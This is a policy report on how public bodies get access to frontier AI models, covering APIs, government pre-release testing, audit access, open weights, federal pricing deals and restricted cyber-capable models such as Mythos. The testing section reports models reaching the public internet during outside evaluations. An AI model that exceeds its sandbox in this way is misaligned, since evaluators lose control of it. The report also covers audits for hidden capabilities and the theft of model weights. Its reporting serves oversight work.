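Chat accounts are the quickest way for the hospital network to start. A doctor can paste in a record and ask for a summary, and the network needs no programmers. But it has little control over how thousands of staff word their requests, and the developer can change the model overnight. Patient data is most likely to leak through the staff themselves, because a doctor who uses a personal account sends a patient's details to a company that may have no contract with the hospital.

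With an API, the network's software takes the record, adds fixed instructions (list current medicines, allergies and outstanding tests, for example) and returns a draft inside the record system. The network can remove names before sending any data out, and log every request. It can also run the same thousand old records through each new version of the model to check whether the summaries have got worse. Dennis and colleagues count being able to build local applications without paying to develop a model among the main advantages of shared access. The network still can't see why the model left something out of a summary, or keep using a version that the developer has retired.

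An API also exposes the developer to distillation, in which someone trains an imitation of a model on its answers. To make this harder, a developer can cap usage, look for suspicious patterns of requests and hide some of the output, such as log-probabilities, which show how probable each possible next token was. Log-probabilities help testers measure performance more precisely, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can also use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

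### Fine-tuning and government clouds

Fine-tuning is further training on the user's data. The network might supply 2,000 records with summaries written by its best doctors, and the developer's computers would adjust a copy of the model until its drafts resembled the doctors' summaries. This works well for teaching house style and local abbreviations, but poorly for teaching facts about a particular patient, which are better included in the request. The adapted version usually stays with the developer, so the network can't take it to another supplier and has to repeat the work when the developer retires the original model.

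Fine-tuning carries risks for both sides. A model can memorise unusual passages from its training examples, so one patient's rare history might turn up in another patient's summary. For the developer, fine-tuning can undo safeguards or, as Charnock and colleagues note, bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary questions don't reveal. Developers still sell fine-tuning for some models. Microsoft's cloud customers, for example, could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o. But developers have good reason to screen the training data and exclude their most dangerous models.

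A copy of a model in a government or national cloud runs in a data centre that meets the government's security rules, sometimes with no internet connection. A health ministry could keep records inside the country, control logins and hold the logs, and the contract might prevent the developer from seeing any requests. The ministry's hospitals still wouldn't have the weights, which the supplier would normally keep behind its own software, and they would depend on the supplier for new versions.

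The developer has another site to protect, with its own administrators. If the site is offline, the developer loses much of its ability to watch for misuse and withdraw capabilities, which Shevlane saw as advantages of the cloud. The fixed cost would probably be too high for one hospital network, so a ministry would have to arrange the service for all its hospitals.

### Early access for government testers

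Government institutes test some models before release, mainly for abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. According to MeriTalk, CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover testing before and after release and allow for work in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

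Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A public model may refuse to write code for an attack because it was trained to, or a separate filter, called a classifier, may block the request. A tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model could have written the code. With the safeguards off, the tester can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

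Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

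The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and another evaluator had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, testers can run their existing tests and catch obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

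Testing models without safeguards can cause problems. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking ability. In AISI's evaluation, the classifiers were off, and the testers had deliberately left the internet connection on so that the model could find its own tools, as a real attacker would.

The agreements are voluntary in both the United States and Britain. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* makes this clear about the company's own agreements. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI's access also depends on the US government, which asked American developers to keep unreleased models from it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on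 Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the US government later dropped the request.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 created a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to any model that crosses the test's threshold before selected partners receive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Concern has also grown about the testers' independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff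 at the Commerce Department's testing centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

A hospital network would benefit from getting the next ordinary version of a model a month early, because its staff could then repeat their tests on old records before the current version was withdrawn. It has little use for a model without safeguards.

### Looking inside the model

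Most of the access described so far is what software testers call black-box access, in which outsiders send inputs to a model and examine its outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model. White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it runs.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than queries. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend on which questions they think of. Suppose the hospital network's model leaves an allergy out of one summary in 10,000. A test on 1,000 old records has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, even though it would occur every other day on average in normal use. Auditors limited to queries also can't distinguish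 the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it. And a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased.

An auditor with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use them to find inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing. The auditor can also search the model's activations for signs of a hidden ability, or try to bring one out by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have background information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. If the hospital network's summaries were poor for children, an auditor might find the cause faster by reading a description of the medical text used in training than by asking the model more questions.

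*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts more weight on queries. This 2024 paper argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's design, and is easy to repeat. The two papers are less opposed than they seem, since the access needed depends on what is being tested. A hospital can learn most of what it needs to know about the accuracy of summaries by testing the model on enough of its own records. But an institute that wants to rule out a concealed dangerous ability can't rely on queries, because finding nothing may only mean that it asked the wrong questions.

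When Casper and colleagues wrote, the outside audits that developers had volunteered for were mostly black-box. Progress since then has been uneven. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. That same month, Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, proposed matching the level of access to the stakes. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a large jump in capability or a release decision that depended on the result.

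A few specialist evaluators have since gained much deeper access. In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

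The argument for placing evaluators inside the company is that testing the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but queries to a finished model can't show how a company monitors its staff's use of an earlier one.

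Even an evaluator with employee-like access may not be able to publish all its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

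Developers also have technical reasons for caution. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone with access to activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of a model, perhaps even its weights. Casper and colleagues suggested reducing this danger by letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without letting them copy the weights. A hospital network would rarely have the staff for such analysis and would do better to ask a university or a national institute to do it.

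### Holding the weights

A public body can be sure of being able to keep using a model without the developer only if it holds the weights. In practice this usually means downloading an open-weight model. The hospital network could run one in its own server room, keep the same version for ten years, and let researchers examine every layer, all without sending patient records outside. The developer would see none of this use and would have no technical means of stopping it. Dennis and colleagues note that India's national AI programme relies on open models to build local applications. They add that a free model can be expensive to run. The network would have to pay for chips and maintenance staff, and do without the newest closed models.

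Developers of closed models have strong reasons not to hand over their weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who stole it would have the developer's product without paying to train it. They could also remove its safeguards and pass on copies that nobody could recall.

Each additional holder of a model's weights gives thieves another place to attack. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cited a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. No company then met the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest insiders. Developers may have improved since then, but few hospital networks could protect weights better than a developer whose whole business depends on them.

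### What deeper access costs the developer

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts to identify the security risks of giving outside evaluators various kinds of access. The risks include theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, stolen passwords, accidental exposure and accounts left open after the work ends. The study, which Google supported, covers independent evaluators but not government regulators. The last three risks also apply to hospitals and ministries, which can reduce them by giving staff only the permissions they need and closing accounts on a fixed date. Good security also gives these bodies a stronger case when they ask for more access.

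Deeper access can make a public body less dependent on a developer for its judgements, its supply of the model, or both. METR could form its own view of Anthropic's work, but only while Anthropic gave it access. A hospital with an open-weight model controls its supply, but may know little about how the model works if nobody on its staff can examine it.

The developer could lose more as access deepens. It can close a stolen chat account within minutes and lose almost nothing, but it cannot recover stolen weights. It will therefore ask for more vetting, secrecy and security at each deeper level, and the public body will have to pay much of the cost. For the hospital network, the best arrangement is probably an API or a copy in a national health cloud, with a month's notice of new versions. The developer would risk little more than it does with any large customer, but the hospitals could not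 keep the model running if the developer withdrew.

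## Who pays: donated credits, nominal prices and public funding

A hospital network that uses a model through an API gets a bill every month, which it could pay in full from its own budget, as an ordinary customer would. In an access partnership, the developer usually covers part of the cost by giving the service away or charging a token sum, and sometimes a government or charity pays instead. Most of these arrangements last only a year or two, so a public body that expects to keep using the model also needs to know what it will pay afterwards.

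### Free accounts and credits

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI began giving scientists, mathematicians and engineers free use of its frontier models. The programme started with 10,000 researchers and should grow to 100,000 through 2027, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Applicants must work at a degree-granting institution with high research activity and describe their research. Each successful applicant may invite up to four colleagues, who count towards the total, so 100,000 users might represent as few as 20,000 research teams. The announcement gives no price for use after the free period.

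The value of the gift is hard to estimate. OpenAI includes it in a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027, which also covers two other schemes described below. One of those, NextGenAI, accounts for $50 million. If the free accounts took up all of the remaining $200 million, they would be worth $2,000 per researcher, but the true figure is presumably lower. OpenAI also did not state whether it valued the accounts at the price it would have charged or at the cost of running the service, which is usually lower.

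NextGenAI began in March 2025 as a consortium of OpenAI and 15 institutions, including Harvard, Oxford, the California State University system, a children's hospital and a public library. *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025) describes OpenAI's $50 million contribution as a mix of research grants, computing funds and API access. An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million, but OpenAI did not publish the actual shares or an end date. Oxford's Bodleian Library is using the API to transcribe rare texts. Students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology can use the computing funds to train and fine-tune their own models.

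Anthropic and Google have offered researchers smaller amounts of credit. In May 2025 Anthropic launched a scheme that gave scientists up to $20,000 in API credits over six months, mainly for work in biology. Google Cloud has offered academics up to $5,000 in research credits, and doctoral students up to $1,000.

A usage credit is a prepaid or donated allowance that the holder can spend only on one developer's models. If a library designs its transcription software around one company's API and the credits run out halfway through the collection, it must either pay that company's price for the rest or adapt its software to another model and check the transcriptions again. Credits therefore suit a project with a clear end much better than a service that people will come to rely on.

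### Public schemes that pool company contributions

A government can collect donations from several companies and distribute them itself. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation leads, does this for American researchers and teachers. AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, says that in one of the pilot's partnerships Mass Open Cloud supplied the chips and storage, Red Hat the software platform, and IBM Research its Granite models and other tools. Applications closed on 1 October 2025. Successful applicants received credits on Mass Open Cloud, and their projects were due to finish in July 2026.

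When those credits ran out, a research team lost access to the computers but could keep using the same open models on other hardware. However, Granite models are not frontier models, so the partnership did little for researchers who needed the strongest systems.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has closer links with frontier developers. A presidential order created it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The following month the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The mission gives researchers at national laboratories and universities access to frontier models. By mid-2026 OpenAI was counting its work for the mission towards its $250 million commitment, but it gave no separate figure for that work, so outsiders cannot tell how the company and the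 taxpayer divide the cost.

A public scheme has two advantages over a developer's own programme. Officials and scientific reviewers can choose the projects, and the scheme can continue if one company leaves. But it needs both government funding and continued donations, and either can stop.

### Cash that leaves the choice open

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity affiliated with the company, makes cash grants. Its People-First AI Fund gave out $50 million in 2025 and another $50 million in October 2026. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 American non-profits sharing the second round, which averages about $307,000 each. They include legal aid offices, local newspapers and arts centres. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI product or none.

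A legal aid office could use a cash grant to hire a translator and a part-time programmer, whom it could not pay in credits, and to buy a year's access to a rival company's model. It could change supplier the next year without asking anyone.

A developer can afford to give more in credits than in cash, because serving a few thousand extra users costs it less than the price it charges, at least when it has chips to spare. For a laboratory that has already chosen a model and has the staff to use it, $300,000 of credits may be better than $100,000 in cash. A charity still working out whether AI is useful to it should prefer the cash.

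| Scheme | Sum | Recipients | Duration | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free accounts, within a commitment of more than $250 million | 10,000 researchers, rising to 100,000 | Through 2027 | No price announced |
| NextGenAI | $50 million in grants, computing money and API access | 15 institutions | From March 2025, with no published end date | Users pay or change model when credits run out |
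| AI Alliance partnership in the National AI Research Resource pilot | Credits matched to each project | Approved researchers and teachers | To July 2026 | Credits stop, but users can keep the open models |
| Genesis Mission | No separate figure from OpenAI | National laboratories and universities | From November 2025 | Depends on the department and each company |
| People-First AI Fund | $50 million in 2025 and $50 million in 2026 | 163 non-profits in 2026 | Separate rounds of grants | Recipients keep whatever they bought or built |

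### The one-dollar agreements

The US government received the cheapest offers, although it could have afforded to pay more. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for federal agencies. Its OneGov programme pools their purchasing by negotiating once with each supplier for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Before the end of September it had reached similar agreements with Anthropic for $1, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. Perplexity, which sells an AI search tool, later joined at 25 cents. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for the first year to agencies on one of its more expensive software plans.

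It is not quite clear what Anthropic's $1 price covered. GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's list of agreements, gave the price as $1 per user, while a purchase guide from the reseller, Carahsoft, described a nominal fee of $1 for participating branches of government. An agency of 10,000 people would pay $10,000 under the first description and $1 under the second, both far less than the price of an ordinary software contract.

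The terms of the offers mattered more than the price. The ChatGPT offer ended on 30 September 2026 for every agency, no matter when it had joined, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. Agencies had a very large free allowance for advanced models for the first 60 days, after which they could buy more in packs. Access to Claude ended with the offer. Google's customers could add users at no cost during the promotion but afterwards "must renew at a per user price", according to Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, which did not state the price.

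Microsoft's terms made later costs easier to predict. Its customers could renew at discounted rates for two more years, according to Carahsoft's *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*. An agency could therefore roughly estimate its costs for the second and third years before committing its staff to the product.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the offers, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA later put the number at roughly 3.5 million. These figures count everyone with access, including people who may not use the tools. OpenAI reported just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

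GSA (2026) also attributed about $1.4 billion of savings to the AI agreements, which works out at $400 for each employee with access. This is close to the $360 annual list price of a Grok licence in Carahsoft's *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov*, so GSA may have compared the nominal fees with list prices for everyone eligible. An agency that would never have bought 10,000 licences at full price has not saved their cost.

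### The argument over cheap offers

Speed is the best reason to accept a nominal price. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said agencies wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". An agency also doesn't have to include a dollar in next year's budget, so a manager can start a trial in August instead of waiting for new money. And an agency could compare ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity side by side for a total of $2.14.

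GSA makes a related case for USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several developers. In *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer argues that the platform spares each agency a security approval that can take months, and spares agencies from running separate pilots on the same problems. This is useful when models change every few weeks, because an agency that spends a year choosing a product may approve one that is already obsolete.

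Rival suppliers have good reason to object to the $1 deals. Ask Sage, which sells an AI platform to government, lodged a protest. According to Centre Law Group's *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*, it argued that a very low first-year price with no clear price for later years could reduce competition when the contract comes up again, and alleged that some of the services lacked required security approvals. A small company cannot give its product to three million people for a year and wait for the revenue. OneGov also started with the biggest suppliers, and at the time of GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* it was concentrating on those with more than $500 million a year in federal sales.

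Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the government gave away its bargaining power. Federal purchasing rules warn agencies about "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost and hopes to recover the loss on later work. According to FedScoop, she thinks the deals may not tie agencies to a product technically, but staff already depend on the tools out of habit. She told a George Mason University webinar that most people stay with what they have because switching is so tiresome. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in a paper on the promotional prices. Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts* made a similar prediction about Copilot once agencies had built it into their daily work.

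If an agency lets an offer lapse and closes its official accounts, some staff will probably carry on using AI through personal accounts and enter official data there. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

Central purchasing can also reduce an agency's leverage over its supplier. A former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation told FedScoop that consolidated contracts may be more efficient, but that an agency needs "the hammer" itself when a supplier falls short. If GSA's contracting officers manage the contract, agency staff who notice a fault can't enforce the terms themselves.

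### What happened when the offers ran out

In September 2026, GSA began charging a platform fee plus the cost of usage for USAi, its own platform, which had been free (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). OpenAI and Anthropic then replaced their $1 offers with discounts on usage, while Google extended its nominal price twice.

| Supplier | Nominal offer | Terms in late November 2026 | Who can buy |
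|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency, to 30 September 2026 | No licence fee and 50% off usage, to December 2028 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Anthropic | $1, to 30 September 2026, then extended by a month | 40% off usage, to January 2029 | Federal, state, local and tribal governments |
| Google | $0.47 per agency, to 30 September 2026 | The same price, to 28 February 2027 | Federal agencies |
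| xAI | $0.42 per agency, to March 2027 | Unchanged | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency, to March 2027 | Unchanged | Federal agencies |

These terms come mainly from GSA's *Buy SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", GSA's current name for AI). None of the five suppliers has moved agencies onto its full list price, which is better than the critics feared, but three of the nominal offers have not ended yet. Google declined to comment on its second extension (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*), so its customers still had no public price for March 2027.

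OpenAI's renewal is the more generous of the two discounts. Its ordinary licence costs $15 per user per month before usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The new agreement waives that fee for 27 months, sets no minimum purchase, and covers a public workforce of about 23 million. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's documents, the agreement also requires OpenAI to report usage and savings to GSA, provides for a joint review of progress after a year, and includes most-favoured pricing, normally a promise that no comparable customer will get a better price.

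But agencies' bills, once fixed at a dollar, now rise with use. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites Gartner analysts who find such costs difficult to predict and Forrester analysts who warn that a few heavy users can account for much of the total. An AI agent working through a long task by itself can use far more tokens than a person asking questions. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and check their consumption regularly.

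Businesses went through a similar change with less protection. In April 2026 Anthropic moved its enterprise customers from fixed subscriptions to a lower seat fee plus standard API rates for all usage. Existing customers switched when they renewed. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported that enterprise customers also had to commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use. Federal agencies avoided that commitment, which suggests that a very large joint buyer keeps some bargaining power even after its staff come to depend on the product.

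The new prices had applied for about two months by early December 2026, too short a time to know whether agencies will use the models less, pay more or change supplier.

### A worked example of lock-in

Lock-in is the state of a user for whom changing supplier has become too costly. The following example is hypothetical. An agency gives ChatGPT to 10,000 staff for $1 in the first year. GSA then fails to agree a renewal, and the agency faces the list price. The $15 monthly licence is OpenAI's real price, and the other figures are assumptions:

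- Usage costs $10 per user per month at list price, so renewal costs $25 per user per month, or $3.0 million a year.
- A rival offers an equally good service for $15 per user per month with usage included, or $1.8 million a year.
- Switching costs $3.0 million once. Each employee loses four hours to retraining and moving saved work, at $60 an hour, which makes $2.4 million. New security checks and rebuilt software cost another $600,000.

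The rival is $1.2 million a year cheaper, but the agency has to recover the cost of switching. It should leave only if the renewal price is higher than the rival's price plus the switching cost divided by the number of years it expects to benefit. Over two years, the threshold is the rival's $1.8 million plus half of the $3.0 million switching cost, or $3.3 million a year.

| Years over which the agency spreads the switching cost | Renewal price above which it should leave | Per user per month | Decision at the $3.0 million list price |
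|---|---|---|---|
| One | $4.8 million a year | $40.00 | Stay |
| Two | $3.3 million a year | $27.50 | Stay |
| Three | $2.8 million a year | $23.33 | Leave |

An agency that looks two years ahead will therefore pay $3.0 million for a service available elsewhere for $1.8 million, and its supplier could raise the price by another 10 per cent, to $3.3 million, without losing it. An agency that considers only this year's budget should accept any price below $4.8 million, which puts it in a far weaker position. If the switching cost were half as large, the two-year threshold would fall from $3.3 million to $2.55 million, and the agency should switch.

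A nominal price can distort a tender. In the same example, the first supplier would charge $1 in the first year and $3.0 million in each of the next two, or about $6 million in total. The rival would charge $5.4 million over the three years but would lose if officials judged bids on the first year's price. Officials can avoid this by asking every bidder for a binding price for all three years.

Under OpenAI's actual agreement, this agency would pay no licence fee and half price for usage, or $600,000 a year, so it would have no reason to leave. Its usage would have to grow fivefold before the annual bill reached $3.0 million, which is possible if staff hand long tasks to AI agents. When the discount ends in December 2028, the agency will have to decide again whether to leave, probably with more of its work built around the product.

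For now, competition gives agencies some protection. A federal agency that had a dispute with OpenAI this winter could switch to Gemini for 47 cents or Grok for 42 cents, at least until the spring, and every developer knows this. The protection depends on several suppliers selling below cost at the same time, which an agency can't count on in 2029.

It can do more to reduce its own switching cost. If it kept a second product in regular use, some staff would already know how to use the alternative. GSA also recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results before making a large purchase. If the agency in the example had first tried ChatGPT with 500 people, switching them to another product would have cost $120,000 of staff time instead of $2.4 million.

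## How developers choose who may use a restricted model

Credits and discounts only help a body that the developer is willing to supply. Under restricted release, developers offer a model only to selected users, usually because it has dangerous capabilities. The leading example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off general sale in April 2026 because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic chose the first users itself.

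### One ability, two uses

Hospitals, banks and water utilities run on software that contains mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash or take control of a system. Finding these flaws is a dual-use skill, as useful to attackers as to security staff. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.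 The software's makers fixed these flaws before Anthropic described them, but a criminal with the same model could have used them to attack a hospital.

Developers cannot easily make a model refuse only attackers, because legitimate security teams make many of the same requests. A team may need to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. When Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June, it diverted some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The company accepted that this would also divert some legitimate requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

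Wide access equips more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to pose as defenders. If developers limit the model to a small group, most defenders have to work without it, and the limit protects them only until someone else releases a similar model.

### What a head start is worth

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Early access lets a defender use that time to find and repair flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older model.

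Organisations without access still benefit when Mozilla repairs Firefox, provided they install the update. But nobody outside a hospital is likely to examine the program that connects its record system to its laboratory machines. Security companies also have a commercial worry. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that those given it might build products their rivals could not match.

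The size of the head start is in dispute. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, David Mussington, a former senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), instead cites researchers who found ten zero-days in Google's Chrome browser by running a mid-tier open-weight model inside software that coordinated several AI agents.

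Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute provide some independent evidence for Anthropic's view. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, which suggests that it was ahead of other models at exploiting flaws, though not necessarily at finding them. But if Mussington is right, restricting Mythos hinders attackers less than Anthropic thinks, and giving another hundred hospitals access would add less danger.

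### How Project Glasswing grew

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected defenders access to Mythos. On 7 April 2026 the company named 11 outside partners: four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three hardware makers (Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Early users included infrastructure operators and the US National Security Agency, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

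Anthropic said the partners' systems made up a very large part of what attackers could reach. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Split equally among the first 50 or so partners, which include several of the world's richest companies, the credits would be worth about $2 million each.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the newcomers were vendors, meaning companies or non-profits whose code other organisations rely on. Every newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

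The US government also influenced the list. In April it opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports. It restricted access in June and began approving lists of partners in July.

In October Anthropic replaced the closed list with three tiers and an open application. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense Access. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations that test security by simulating attacks. Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access.

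### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The numbers fell sharply between discovery and repair:

- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
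- Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical.
- Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws.
- Maintainers had repaired 75 of those.

Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thought it had missed some repairs. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. In early June, Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 repairs among the 1,596 flaws of all severities that maintainers knew about, or 6 per cent. About five months after the launch, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 repairs. Those repairs covered under one per cent of Anthropic's 26,153 findings but about 8 per cent of the roughly 2,550 reported to maintainers, which is the fairer measure. About 2,100 reported flaws still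 had no confirmed repair.

A programme that admits more users without helping anyone repair flaws may therefore lengthen the queue of flaws awaiting repair. At the launch Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August it added a $35 million fund, described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund pays in Claude credits, which maintainers can use to draft and test repairs but not to hire another maintainer.

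### A separate offer to states and local agencies

StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic committed up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government. California and Texas joined at the start. Large local bodies, such as port and water authorities, might get additional places.

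GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports a cap of 100 members, which is small for a country with tens of thousands of local governments. Its headline is misleading. According to StateScoop, the credits are for publicly available models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and the programme is separate from Glasswing. Members also get weekly training and support from Anthropic's engineers, which may help a small county more than the credits do. An ordinary model may be enough for many agencies to begin with. Anthropic said that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 flaws within hours.

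### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched a cyber-defence programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully restricted. Anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5, but researchers and organisations had to pass OpenAI's vetting to use a version with fewer restrictions. OpenAI kept a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited release.

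In June, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits began working with open-source maintainers to turn security findings into fixes. More than 30 projects signed up, including the programming language Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

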